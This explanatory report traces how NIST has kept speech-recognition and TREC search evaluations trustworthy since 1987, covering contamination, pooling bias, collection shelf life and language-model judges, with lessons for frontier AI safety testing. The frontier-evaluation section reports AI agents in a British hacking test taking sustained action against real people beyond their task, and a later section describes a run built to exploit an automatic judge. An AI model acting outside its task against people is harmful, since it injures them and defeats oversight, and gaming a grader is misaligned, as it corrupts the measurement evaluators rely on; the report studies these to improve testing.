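# Keeping evaluation suites trustworthy for decades: lessons from NIST for frontier AI safety testing

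## What does it take to keep a test useful for decades?

An evaluation suite is a set of tests, with their data, scoring rules and instructions, that people use together to measure one kind of system, such as a search engine or a speech-to-text program. The test set is the questions or recordings, with their answers, used to score systems. A long-lived suite also needs a steward, a body that builds, guards and updates it, retires parts that are no longer useful, and reports the results. In a shared evaluation, many groups run their systems on the same new data and a neutral body scores them all.

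In a national school-leaving exam, the suite consists of the papers, the marking scheme and the rules for the exam hall. The test set is this year's questions with their model answers, and the steward is the exam board. The shared evaluation takes place when pupils from every school sit the same unseen paper on the same day and the board's examiners mark it. Universities trust the grades partly because no school marks its own pupils.

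The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has set and scored tests for speech recognition since 1987 and for text search since 1992. Congress founded the agency in 1901 because, according to NIST (2009), American measurement lagged behind that of Britain and Germany, which was holding industry back. It was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, when a trade act renamed it and widened its mission to include helping American companies compete. The agency kept what NIST describes as its traditional function as the lead laboratory for measurement.

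NIST is part of the Department of Commerce. According to *NIST*, a short guide from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, the agency does not regulate industries or enforce mandatory standards. A poor score in a NIST test therefore carries no legal penalty by itself, and the score has influence only if people believe it.

### Why sponsors wanted a neutral scorer

The demand for neutral scoring grew out of distrust. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of a pioneer of speech recognition, describes how John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, helped bring most American work on machine translation and speech recognition to a halt in the 1960s. Pierce first chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Then, in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, he accused speech researchers of selling "glamour" and "deceit"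 to their funders. He called their typical project "an experience, not an experiment", because it ended with an elaborate system that did little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything certain from it.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for much of the US military's research, kept funding some speech work until the mid-1970s, then stopped for about ten years (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*). When Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986, he needed an answer to Pierce. He took one from Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which had been comparing its own algorithms on fixed data with a fixed, automatic measure of error. Wayne applied the same method to rival research groups, which all got the same task and training material and knew the scoring rule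 in advance.

*Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) calls NIST the "neutral agent". NIST wrote and maintained the scoring software, and the organisers withheld the final test data until the day of the test. Participants also had to explain their methods to the sponsor and to one another when the results came out.

A sponsor gains from this because a laboratory that scores itself can choose the recordings, decide what counts as an error and report only the runs that went well. Even honest rivals may disagree. In a 1950s American comparison of two ways of indexing documents, experts in the two systems judged the results but never agreed on which of the retrieved documents were relevant, and the organisers cancelled further testing.

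Researchers grumbled that frequent testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. Skeptics who shared Pierce's view objected more fundamentally that measurement can't make an impossible task possible, any more than it can turn water into gasoline. They had a point, because a neutral score shows how well a system does a task, not whether a full solution is possible or worth the money. Slowly rising scores eventually overcame this objection. In Liberman's account, they gave funders proof of gradual progress, which justified steady funding over several decades when no great commercial success had yet appeared.

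Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, go further and argue that only a programme built around measurement could have won funding in the mid-1980s, at least in America. Church and Liberman are both insiders, since they worked in the field at the time and Liberman's institution owes its existence to a DARPA grant. Still, the order of events fits their account. Speech research went a decade without DARPA money, then DARPA funded a programme built around measurement, and its support was continuous after that.

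### Speech recognition from 1987

The Bureau's first benchmark test for DARPA was in March 1987. Recognisers from Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN transcribed sentences that volunteers had read aloud, in a restricted domain with a vocabulary of roughly a thousand words. Further rounds followed in October 1987, June 1988 and February 1989. NIST (1989) named the research institute SRI and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory among the early participants, and expected AT&T Bell Laboratories, Pierce's old employer, to join for the February 1989 round. In March 1987 each laboratory could still use its own scoring software, and NIST wrote a common program afterwards.

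Later series tested systems on harder speech and new tasks. NIST's *Benchmark Tests* (2007), a list kept by its speech group, includes tests on broadcast news from 1996 to 1999 and on telephone conversations from 1997 to 2001. Two more series, one on recognising speakers and one on recognising languages, began in 1996 and were still running when the group last updated the list in 2008. The Rich Transcription evaluations, from 2002 to 2009, aimed for transcripts that were easier for people to read and more useful to machines. Some of their tasks required systems to work out who spoke when, and from 2005 the series concentrated on recordings of meetings, according to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*.

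NIST also ran an open series on machine translation from 2000 to 2015 and one on speech in difficult acoustic conditions from 2017 to 2020. NIST's *Past Projects* lists both, along with many evaluations that the agency carried out for defence and intelligence sponsors. These series ended, but NIST kept the arrangement in which a sponsor sets a problem, many groups attempt it, and the agency measures how they did.

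### Text search from Cranfield to TREC

Researchers were routinely testing search systems long before NIST got involved. Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at an aeronautical college in Cranfield, England, and a small group of co-workers spent much of the 1960s comparing rival schemes for indexing documents. They found that simple keywords worked about as well as elaborate classifications, which caused a long and bitter argument. Their method stayed in use after the argument ended. The group had built a test collection, which consists of a set of documents, a set of requests for information, and a record of which documents answer which request. Anyone with a search system can run it on such a collection and get a score.

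The Cranfield collection held 1,400 documents and 225 requests. Voorhees (2007) reports in *TREC* that dissatisfaction with research based on such test collections was growing by 1990. Research groups sometimes used the same collections but made no concerted effort to use the same measures or compare results across systems. Commercial search companies doubted that techniques proven on so few documents would work on their far larger holdings. Some experimenters wondered whether test collections had outlived their usefulness.

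In 1991 DARPA asked NIST to build a large test collection for Tipster, its programme on text processing. NIST offered to also organise a workshop on the wider problems of using such collections, and DARPA agreed. The first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) followed in 1992. Its early collections held between half a million and a million documents, too many to check against every request. NIST's assessors therefore judged only the documents that the participating systems ranked highest, a technique known as pooling.

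TREC's stated goals include more exchange between industry, universities and government, and a faster route from laboratory to commercial product. The organisers rank the entries but declare no winner, and TREC forbids participants to use their results in advertising or recruitment. That rule presumably removes some of the temptation to build a system just for the test, and it may make it easier for competing firms to share their methods.

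TREC is still running. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) reports that 73 groups from 23 countries took part in 2025. The ten tracks, as TREC calls its separate challenges, included some that would have made little sense to participants in 1992, such as video search, product search and writing answers that cite their source documents.

### Four duties

To keep a test suite useful for decades, its steward has to keep the questions secret, keep scores comparable over time, retire items that no longer measure anything, and keep people's trust when governments change.

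Unseen questions matter because a system that has already seen the test material gets a score that overstates its ability. This exposure is called contamination. Preventing it was fairly simple for the speech groups of 1987, since the steward could withhold the recordings. It is harder with AI models that learn from enormous quantities of text. The newsroom The Markup interviewed people who had designed tests for such models and learned that many widely used tests are years old. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that older tests are more likely to have ended up in the models' training data.

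Scores from different years show a trend only if the tests are comparable. If a system gets 80 per cent one year and its successor gets 85 per cent the next, the successor may be better or the second test may have been easier. Funders need to know which in order to tell whether their money is producing progress.

Tests also wear out. Once the best systems all score near the top (saturation), the test can no longer separate them. A test can also stop reflecting real conditions, as Cranfield's did when commercial collections outgrew its 1,400 documents. Someone then has to announce that the test should no longer be used to judge current systems, and people who have built their work around it may object. TREC has a routine for deciding whether its tests should continue. Its call for 2027 required every current track to be proposed again in order to continue. In robotics, where shared suites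 are younger, *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) foresees a need for consortia that would phase out old versions, rotate hidden tests and deal with leaks.

A steward has to keep people believing a test's results, and it has less control over this than over its other duties. NIST sits inside a department whose head the president appoints, and its speech and search evaluations have carried on under presidents of both parties. If readers suspect that politics shaped a result from one administration, that result can be of little use in the next, even if the measurement was sound.

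These duties conflict, most plainly when a test needs both unseen questions and comparable scores. If an exam board set the same paper every year, its scores would be easy to compare, but within a few years they would be worthless because every tutor in the country would know the questions. David Pallett, who ran the speech tests, saw the problem in the first round. The rules forbade laboratories to tune their systems by repeatedly running the test sentences, but allowed them to reuse the sentences to compare techniques. In *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, Pallett (1987) conceded that reuse on this scale "constitutes training on test material" and would limit the sentences' later usefulness.

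TREC's main search task instead used new requests each year. Voorhees warns that a difference between one year's scores and the next is likely to come from the change of collection, so the scores alone cannot show improvement. A steward can combine new and fixed material. From 2022 to 2025, TREC's video search task gave systems new queries every year along with a fixed set. NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 2025* describes this arrangement as a way to measure progress.

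### Frontier safety evaluations

Since about 2023 governments have wanted a different kind of test, the frontier safety evaluation. It checks whether one of the most advanced AI models has a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, or a dangerous tendency, or whether the safeguards around the model hold. AI developers run these tests on their own models. Government bodies also run them, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and a US centre at NIST, known as CAISI from June 2025 and as CAISSI since autumn 2026. By October 2026 the British institute had been doing this work for three years, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

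Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions, and governments use them to decide whether to step in. Both have to decide before anyone has seen what the model does when millions of people use it, because the decisions cannot easily wait for that evidence. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House settled a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack.

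Testing can itself do harm. That same month, the British institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest tests of this sort and tightened its controls. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the institute was ready to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October. The search engines tested at TREC never did anything like this, and the worst outcome of a bad test there was a misleading table of scores. But if a frontier evaluation misses a dangerous capability, a developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs.

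## How does TREC build a test collection, and how long does it stay fair?

Planning for a TREC year starts the autumn before. Researchers who want to run a track send the programme committee a proposal of up to four pages covering the task, the documents, the plan for judging results and what they expect to learn. For 2027, proposals were due on 27 September 2026 and decisions by 16 October. TREC warned applicants that the committee would generally have to end an existing track to make room for a new one.

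In spring, the volunteer coordinators release the documents with some practice queries, and teams spend a couple of months building their systems. The test consists of topics, which are statements of what somebody wants to know, written in more detail than that person would type into a search box. In TREC's classic task, the topics are written by NIST's assessors, most of whom are contractors with a background in analysis. They try a few searches first to estimate how many documents are relevant. TREC prefers topics with few relevant documents, because the assessors then have a fair chance of finding nearly all of them.

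Once TREC releases the test topics, teams typically have only two to three weeks to run their systems and submit the results, called runs. A run might list the top 1,000 documents for each topic, best first. Nobody can leak the answers at this stage because the assessors haven't produced them yet.

After the deadline, NIST pools the top documents from many runs for each topic and gives each pool to an assessor, normally the person who wrote the topic. The assessor marks each document as relevant or not, without knowing which system found it. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) says this work takes six contractors two to four weeks for a typical track. Soboroff manages TREC at NIST, but the article gives personal views.

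NIST then scores the runs. The simplest measure is precision at ten, the share of a system's first ten documents that are relevant. Average precision is higher when a system ranks relevant documents early and lower when it misses them. Many recent tracks grade relevance on a scale and use nDCG, which is higher when better documents are nearer the top and equals 1 for a perfect ordering.

TREC's *Call for Participation* for 2026 scheduled the release of scores to teams for around 30 September and a meeting at NIST in Maryland for mid-November. The teams' papers on their methods appear in the proceedings the following February. Outside researchers get the collection later, so that participants can publish first. NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC)*, an overview with a chart running to 2020, gives a total of about 200 test collections.

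New topics each year protect the annual exercise, but they do much less for researchers who use the collection afterwards. Those researchers can see the topics and the judgments, so they can adjust a system until its score rises. No assessor reads what a new system finds, so only documents that assessors marked relevant in the original year can count as relevant.

### The advertising rule

TREC's ban on advertising is narrower in the agreement that every participating organisation signs than in the calls for participants. The agreement bars advertisements in newspapers, magazines and journals, as well as press releases to national or international media. Companies may still mention results in marketing leaflets and on websites if the claims are accurate, name the measure and refer readers to the full proceedings. They may not compare themselves with another named team on an individual test.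 TREC can exclude violators from future rounds.

TREC was never a product test, so a company may enter a research prototype instead of the product it sells, or deliberately weaken one part of a system to study another. TREC explains that results on the same task are comparable, but what they represent may vary widely. Buyers who used the ranking to choose a product would often be misled, and companies that feared bad publicity might stop taking part.

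### How a pool can wrong a latecomer

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, take part in a small evaluation, and NIST can judge only the top two documents from each. All three systems return document 1, and their other documents are all different, so the assessor reads four documents and marks documents 1 and 2 as relevant. A year later, somebody tests a new system, D, on the same collection.

| System | First document | Second document | Score |
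|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (relevant) | 2 (relevant) | 2 out of 2 |
| B | 1 (relevant) | 3 (not relevant) | 1 out of 2 |
| C | 4 (not relevant) | 1 (relevant) | 1 out of 2 |
| D, the latecomer | 5 (nobody judged it) | 1 (relevant) | 1 out of 2 |

Document 5 is relevant, but it was not in the pool, so it was never judged, and the scoring rule treats every unjudged document as not relevant. D therefore ties with B and C when it should tie with A. The more relevant documents a new system finds that the other systems missed, the more this rule lowers its score.

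A collection is reusable if it rarely scores latecomers unfairly in this way. Voorhees's *Building Reusable Test Collections* describes a check called "leave out uniques". The tester picks one team, deletes from the answer key every relevant document that only this team found, and scores all the runs again. The chosen team is then scored as if it had arrived late. In the toy pool, only A found document 2. Without that document in the key, A drops to one out of two and ties with B and C, so the toy collection fails the check.

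In a real collection, the tester repeats this for each team and compares the old and new rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings about 0 and reversed rankings −1. A tau of 0.9 means 5 per cent of the pairs have swapped order.

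The check has exposed problems in a 2017 track, for which TREC tried to reduce the amount of judging with an algorithm that favours documents from the runs that have yielded the most relevant ones so far. When Voorhees applied the check, a run dropped as many as 11 places when ranked by precision at ten. The collection had too few judgments and was less reusable than TREC had hoped. In a related simulation, one run had 98 relevant documents among its first 100 on a single topic, and it supplied a third of all the relevant documents that the algorithm chose. A set of relevant documents built this way favours systems similar to the run that supplied many of them, so Voorhees argues that the aim should be an unbiased set, even if it is smaller.

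The "leave out uniques" check can only use existing runs, so it won't reveal a problem if every system of the period misses the same sort of document.

Chris Buckley, Darrin Dimmick, Ian Soboroff and Ellen Voorhees described a bias of this sort in 2007. Documents that contain the words of the topic's title tend to rank near the top. TREC's early collections were small enough that a pool of the top 100 documents from each run also included documents that answered the request in other words. In a much larger collection, so many documents contain the title words that the top 100 may include little else. The answer key then favours systems that look for title words. Deepening the pools in proportion to the collection would solve this, but the judging would cost too much.

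### Old collections and neural systems

Neural search systems learn from examples to match texts by meaning as well as by shared words. An answer key made before they existed seemed likely to score them unfairly. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, tested this concern by simulation. They used the 2019 round of TREC's Deep Learning track, which tested search with large amounts of training data and had pooled both neural and traditional runs. The track had 43 queries. Its document task received 27 neural runs and 11 traditional ones, and its short-passage task received 26 neural and 11 traditional.

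Yilmaz and colleagues simulated what would have happened if only traditional systems had contributed to the pool. They split the traditional runs at random into two groups, built a pool from the top ten documents of one group's runs, and used it to score all the other runs. They compared the resulting ranking with the ranking under the full judgments and averaged the results over ten splits. They then repeated the process with pools built from half of the neural runs.

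Pools built from traditional runs produced inaccurate rankings of neural systems. With nDCG over the first ten results, tau was 0.68 for documents and 0.57 for passages, compared with 0.84 and 0.87 when the pool came from neural runs. On a measure that depends only on the position of the first relevant result, tau with traditional pools was close to zero. A researcher using such a collection could easily conclude that a better neural system was worse than a traditional one.

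The comparison is uneven, however, because the neural pools drew on 13 or 14 runs (half of 27) and the traditional pools on only five or six (half of 11). Traditional pools were also worse at ranking other traditional systems, which suggests that their size was part of the problem. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledged that more runs, and more varied ones, might have given better pools.

Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, collected new human judgments instead. They used the TREC-8 collection of 1999, which has 50 topics and about 525,000 documents, mostly newspaper articles and government publications. Forty-one teams had submitted 129 runs to TREC-8. NIST pooled the top 100 documents for each topic from 71 of these runs, and its assessors judged 86,830 documents, an average of more than 1,700 per topic.

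The researchers added five new runs, three of them from neural systems. They pooled the top 50 documents from each of these and from 52 of the 1999 runs that NIST had never pooled. Removing the documents that assessors had already judged in 1999 left 3,842. New assessors looked at the old judgments to learn how strict the 1999 assessors had been, then judged these documents without knowing which systems had found them.

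Only 158 of the 3,842 documents were relevant, about 4 per cent, and the assessors found no new relevant documents for 18 of the 50 topics. Voorhees and colleagues then ranked all 134 runs by average precision, once with the old answer key and once with the enlarged one. Tau between the two rankings was 0.993, which means that about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs changed order. For precision at ten, tau was 0.999.

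Those figures make the collection look slightly better than it is, because 129 of the 134 runs came from 1999 and most of those were used to build the answer key. The five newer runs are better evidence, and their positions barely changed.

| New run | How it works | Rank with 1999 judgments | Rank with added judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Weighs the words that a topic and a document share | 76 | 74 |
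| BM25 + RM3 | Searches again with words from its first results | 50 | 50 |
| monoBERT | A neural model reorders BM25's results | 52 | 51 |
| TCT-ColBERT | A neural model compares texts as strings of numbers | 96 | 96 |
| uniCOIL | A neural model learns how much each word should count | 85 | 84 |

These ranks are based on averages over 50 topics, and ranks on single topics were less stable. On one topic with only 28 known relevant documents, the assessors found four more, and monoBERT rose 53 places.

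The neural systems in the study were not very good. Their developers had trained them on other material, nobody tuned them for this collection, and two of the three did worse than plain BM25. A stronger neural system might have found more relevant documents that the 1999 assessors never saw. Voorhees and colleagues concede this but think the collection is unlikely to score such a system very unfairly. That would happen only if the system found many unknown relevant documents and ranked them above most of the known ones, on many topics. Two of the three researchers work at NIST and have an interest in the collection's reputation, but the assessors did not know the source of each document, which limits how far that interest could have influenced the result.

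Human searchers are a large part of why the collection has lasted. Thirteen of the 1999 runs were manual, meaning that a person helped, for instance by rewording queries and reading results. Only these runs found 1,131 of the 4,728 relevant documents. When the researchers deleted those documents and tried to recover them with the new pools, they recovered fewer than 100. TCT-ColBERT found 50 of them and BM25 + RM3 only two, so the neural systems were finding different documents. The ranking still barely changed after the deletion (tau of 0.98), largely because the manual runs were so far ahead that they stayed on top without those documents.

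The two studies are compatible because the simulation pooled only ten documents from each of a handful of runs, while TREC-8 pooled 100 from each of 71. An old collection can be fair to new kinds of system if its builders pooled enough documents from enough runs. Voorhees and colleagues admit that this is hard to do today, because TREC-8 was one of the most expensive collections TREC ever built and is small by current standards.

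The Deep Learning track ran into this problem in 2021, when its organisers enlarged the passage collection nearly sixteenfold. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) reports that so many passages were relevant that there were "serious concerns" about whether the collection could be reused, and about scores bunching near the top. NIST now discourages use of the 2021 collection. In 2022 the organisers had NIST's assessors judge only passages, then applied those labels to the documents the passages came from, and they were more confident in the resulting collection.

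Shallow pools can also badly misrank individual submissions even when the overall tau is high. In 2020 TREC built a collection of COVID-19 research in hurried rounds, with little time for judging in the early ones. Voorhees rescored the first round's submissions after the second round had added judgments. The rankings before and after, by precision at five, had a tau of 0.95, but one submission moved 33 places.

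### Do collections expire?

Reuse, like missing judgments, can make an old collection less fair. Over the years, researchers may fit their systems, even unintentionally, to the opinions of the particular people who judged it. For example, developers often train a new search model to imitate an older one that scored well on a popular collection. The new model then inherits some of that collection's quirks without being trained on its judgments.

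In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect in the passage collection from the 2019 Deep Learning track, which was also used in the pooling simulation. The collection was still in heavy use, with 32 citations at two search conferences in 2024. Eight academics who study search, two for each of the 43 topics, rejudged all the passages that NIST's assessors had rated at least slightly relevant, plus a sample of the rest. Each judged 1,125 passages on average.

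The new judges often disagreed with the old ones, and more than in earlier studies of this kind. This was partly because the 2019 topics were search queries with no explanation of what the person wanted. One read "is cdg airport in main paris". Two judges agreed that the ideal answer would give a distance or travel time, but one also gave some credit to passages that only placed the airport near Paris, while the other rejected most of these.

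Despite the disagreement, the systems ranked in nearly the same order under the old and new judgments, with a tau of about 0.88 to 0.90. Voorhees found a similar result for TREC collections of the 1990s. One assessor's quirks mostly cancel out over many topics, as long as they don't favour a particular system.

Some newer systems were exceptions. Those that used the language model GPT-4o to reorder BM25's results fell significantly under the new judgments. Overfitting to the 2019 assessors could explain this, but Parry and colleagues think the more likely cause is that such models are sensitive to the order in which they receive the passages. The same model held its place better when it started from a stronger list, and RankZephyr, a smaller model trained to be less sensitive to order, often rose. The falls show that the collection's rankings of these systems are fragile, but they don't establish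 the cause.

Parry and colleagues treated the new human judgments as a search system's ranking and scored them against NIST's original answers. The best combination of human judgments reached an nDCG of about 0.81 over the first ten results, and leading systems, including RankZephyr, already reach 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored 0.90 would agree with the 2019 assessors more closely than other careful people do, and much of that extra agreement would probably reflect the assessors' quirks.

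So the collection can still be used to separate good systems from bad ones, but not to determine which of the best is better at putting relevant passages first. Systems have more room to improve at finding everything relevant. When only judged passages are counted, the human rankings had 86 per cent of the relevant ones in their top 100, compared with about 69 per cent for the best systems tested. Checking whether the collection had expired took thousands of new judgments, and Parry and colleagues hope to find a way that takes less work.

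### Language models as judges

Human judging is generally the main cost of a test collection, according to *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020). A large language model can grade a passage's relevance to a query in seconds, for a tiny fraction of what an assessor costs. If its grades were good enough, TREC could afford to judge deep pools again, and for far more topics.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, 2024) compared NIST's fully manual judging with three methods that used a language model to different degrees. It covered 77 runs from 19 teams in TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which systems search for documents and write an answer from them. The fully automatic method, which used an open-source tool called UMBRELA, produced a ranking of the runs that closely matched the one from manual judging,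 with a tau of 0.89. Adding human help to the tool brought no clear improvement. The study concluded that automatic judgments can replace manual ones for measuring how well a run does overall.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, examined the same data and disagreed. Very weak systems are easy for any judge to spot, so including them raises tau. Among the top 20 systems, tau was 0.51, which means the two kinds of judge disagreed on the order of about a quarter of the pairs. The automatic judge was least reliable among the best systems, which researchers usually need to beat to claim an advance. The human judgments covered only 27 queries, so chance may account for some of the disagreement.

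Clarke's team had also entered a run designed to exploit the automatic judge. The team collected the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then a language model compare the best in pairs. The run came fifth under automatic judging and 28th under human judging.

A team can produce the same effect without bad intentions. In a simulation, Clarke and Dietz used UMBRELA's grades to reorder the results of every system in the track. Most systems improved by human standards, which gives honest developers a good reason to build such a grader into their products. But once they do, the tool is grading rankings it helped produce. Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA's judging, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 under human judging. Among the top five systems, those ranked higher by the automatic judging tended to be ranked lower by the human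 judging.

This is the circularity objection, which *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had raised before most of the experiments. It also offered two replies. The judge might be too expensive to run as a search engine, or it might have information that the systems it judges lack. The first reply is weak because a developer can use an expensive model to reorder only a few dozen results, much as Clarke's team did.

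Soboroff accepts the second reply, but only for a judge with inside knowledge, such as human judgments on the test's own topics. Otherwise, a system gets a perfect score by agreeing with the model's answers, so a system that is better than the model loses points wherever it differs. A better language model that appears later will therefore look worse than the old one on any collection the old one judged, which is a serious defect in a collection meant to last for decades.

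Human answer keys also impose a ceiling, as the 0.81 in the shelf-life study shows. People make mistakes and disagree with one another, so defenders of automatic judging can fairly call the human standard unreliable. Soboroff himself cites results from a major commercial search engine in which a language model labelled more accurately than outside workers. But a language model's errors are likely to match those of search systems that use the same model or a closely related one, whereas a human assessor's errors have no particular connection with any competing system. Clarke and Dietz cite *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* for experimental evidence that language-model judges favour search systems that use language models.

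Recent work mostly favours dividing the work between language models and human assessors. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) recommends using language models to reduce human effort, for example by picking out the systems that merit a full human evaluation. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) checked whether the models reached the right verdicts and based them on the right passages. They used a collection in which human assessors had highlighted the passages that answered each query, gave language models similar instructions, and compared both the passages and the verdicts. They concluded that the models could substantially reduce human work but could not replace the assessors.

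### How TREC judges now

TREC combines judgments by human assessors and language models, and the balance between them has depended at least as much on the shortage of assessors' time as on principle. The 2025 RAG track had 105 topics. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that for the search task, NIST's assessors judged only 22 of them, and only the three runs that each group had marked as most important. A group of language models from several developers also graded relevance. For written answers, language models listed the facts that a good answer should contain. In the more careful versions of the scoring, assessors corrected this list, and in the most careful version they also checked the answers against it. The topics were also largely machine-generated, because writing such long requests by hand was too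 cumbersome.

Another 2025 track relied more heavily on a machine. Its participants had to predict which of more than a thousand simulated specialist language models would best answer a given question. NIST's assessors wrote 50 questions that three existing models had answered poorly, and the organisers planned for assessors to judge the specialists' answers too. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that this plan was only partly carried out. NIST supplied correct answers to 37 questions, and GPT-5 compared the specialists' answers with them. GPT-5 therefore had access to a human answer that the contestants lacked, which is the kind of inside knowledge Soboroff requires. But the specialists gave even partly useful answers to only 16 of the 37 questions, which left very little to rank participants on.

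In its call for 2027 tracks, TREC describes automatic judging as a research topic that is not yet accepted practice, though necessary for tasks in which systems write text. Organisers may use it if they explain how they will validate it. A high correlation with past TREC rankings, such as the 0.89 from 2024, isn't enough on its own. TREC also tells organisers to plan for judging without NIST's staff, because NIST cannot predict that far ahead how many assessors it will have.

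In 2026 TREC also added AutoJudge, a track that compares automatic judges. Teams submit automatic judgments of the runs from other tracks before the official human judgments exist, so no model can have memorised the answers. The organisers, who include Clarke and Dietz, then rank the automatic judges by how closely their judgments match those of the human assessors.

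## How did NIST run speech recognition tests as the technology changed?

Speech tests avoid the pooling problem because a person transcribes each recording, and that reference transcript can be used to score any recogniser, including ones invented later. But the steward still has to keep the recordings from developers until the test, and each round needs new recordings that are about as hard as the previous round's.

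### The procedure of 1987 to 1989

The sentences for the first rounds came from Resource Management, a collection recorded at Texas Instruments. The planners set aside about half of the recordings for training and divided the rest into a development test set and an evaluation test set. Each set had 1,200 sentences for speaker-dependent systems, which train on the voice of the person they will transcribe, and another 1,200 for speaker-independent systems, which transcribe people whose voices were not in the training data.

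With shared training data, a laboratory couldn't win just by owning more recordings. The development set gave teams something to practise on, so they didn't need to look at the evaluation set. NIST used both sets sparingly. Processing was slow in 1987, so Pallett picked only 100 sentences for each kind of system, all from the development set. NIST released none of the evaluation recordings before February 1989, and it still had some in reserve after the October 1989 round.

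Speakers' voices, like test sentences, can leak from a test into training data. According to Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, 8 of the 12 speakers in the June 1988 test also appeared in another set of recordings, which laboratories could have used to train speaker-independent systems. Researchers noticed this in May and agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers. Otherwise, some systems would have been trained on the voices of test speakers who were supposed to be new to them.

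Laboratories received the test recordings late, which left little time to tune their systems. For the March 1987 meeting, the recordings arrived in the last week of February. The schedule was looser for the first test on newspaper text, a dry run in 1992. NIST sent out discs on 17 January, collected results on 17 February and returned scores two days later, just before the workshop (Pallett, 1992, *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results*).

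At these workshops, DARPA-funded groups discussed their results, and NIST circulated its analysis of the March 1987 tests within that community. In 1992 the teams complained that the training data had arrived too late, and one described its results as "little more than pilot tests for debugging purposes". NIST agreed that comparing laboratories would be inconclusive, so it published the lowest error rate for each part of the test without naming the system that achieved it. This probably made it easier for teams to bring unfinished work, because they did not have to defend a bad score in public.

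In 1987 the programme also tested systems on live speech. Three people visited Carnegie Mellon and BBN and read 30 sentences each. The recognisers were so slow that they processed only three to five sentences in a half-hour session, and the laboratories ran the rest afterwards. Error rates were similar to those for the recorded speakers, but higher than for some of the practised speakers whom laboratories used in demonstrations, so a demonstration could make a system look better than it was. The visits took a lot of work, and the programme dropped them in 1988.

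### Counting errors

In the first round, each laboratory scored itself, and the outputs were hard to compare. Carnegie Mellon's system sometimes printed "CITRUS-1", apparently its label for one pronunciation of "citrus". BBN's system treated San Diego as two words, while the official word list had it as one. For the October 1987 round, NIST distributed a single scoring program that combined the best features of several laboratories' programs, so two systems that produced the same words got the same score.

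The program lines up a system's output with the reference transcript in the way that requires the fewest corrections. It then counts three kinds of error: substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). The word error rate is

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference.

Suppose the speaker says, "the committee will meet on Friday morning to decide whether the old bridge can stay open for the whole summer", and the system prints, "the committee meet on Friday mourning to decide weather the old bridge can stay open up for the whole summer". The output has two substitutions ("mourning" and "weather"), one deletion ("will") and one insertion ("up"). Four errors in 20 spoken words give an error rate of 20 per cent.

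The error rate can exceed 100 per cent because insertions have no limit. In October 1987 systems also had to run without a grammar, which is a set of rules about which words may follow which. Pallett's typical figures for the worst of these results are 78 per cent substitutions, 75 per cent insertions and 1.5 per cent deletions, which add up to more than 150 per cent.

Scores also depend on the rules chosen for scoring. From June 1988, NIST did not count confusions between words that sound alike as errors if the system was running without a grammar, because sound alone couldn't distinguish them. Under that rule, the example above would score 10 per cent instead of 20. Melvyn Hunt, a researcher in Ottawa, pointed out that the scoring program undercounts errors when a system gets most words wrong, because it finds accidental matches and pairs up unrelated errors. The bias was tiny for good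 systems, but in one of Hunt's simulations the program reported an insertion rate of 73 per cent when the true rate was 100.

The measure also gives every word equal weight. A missing "the" rarely changes the meaning, but it counts as much as a wrong destination. NIST's software could report such harmless errors separately, but they still counted in the main score.

### A sequence of harder tasks

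After Resource Management, which had a thousand-word vocabulary, the programme added spontaneous spoken air travel queries, then moved on to newspaper text, broadcast news, telephone conversations and meetings. The table gives the lowest error rates from some of these tests. The first rate is approximate because it is the sum of the rates that Pallett considered representative of the best systems in that round.

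| Task | Round | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Management sentences, with a grammar | October 1987 | about 6.5% |
| Newspaper text read aloud by strangers, 5,000-word vocabulary | February 1992 | 17.1% |
| The same, 20,000-word vocabulary | February 1992 | 37.9% |
| Broadcast news | 1998 | 13.5% |
| Telephone conversations | March 2000 | 25.4% |
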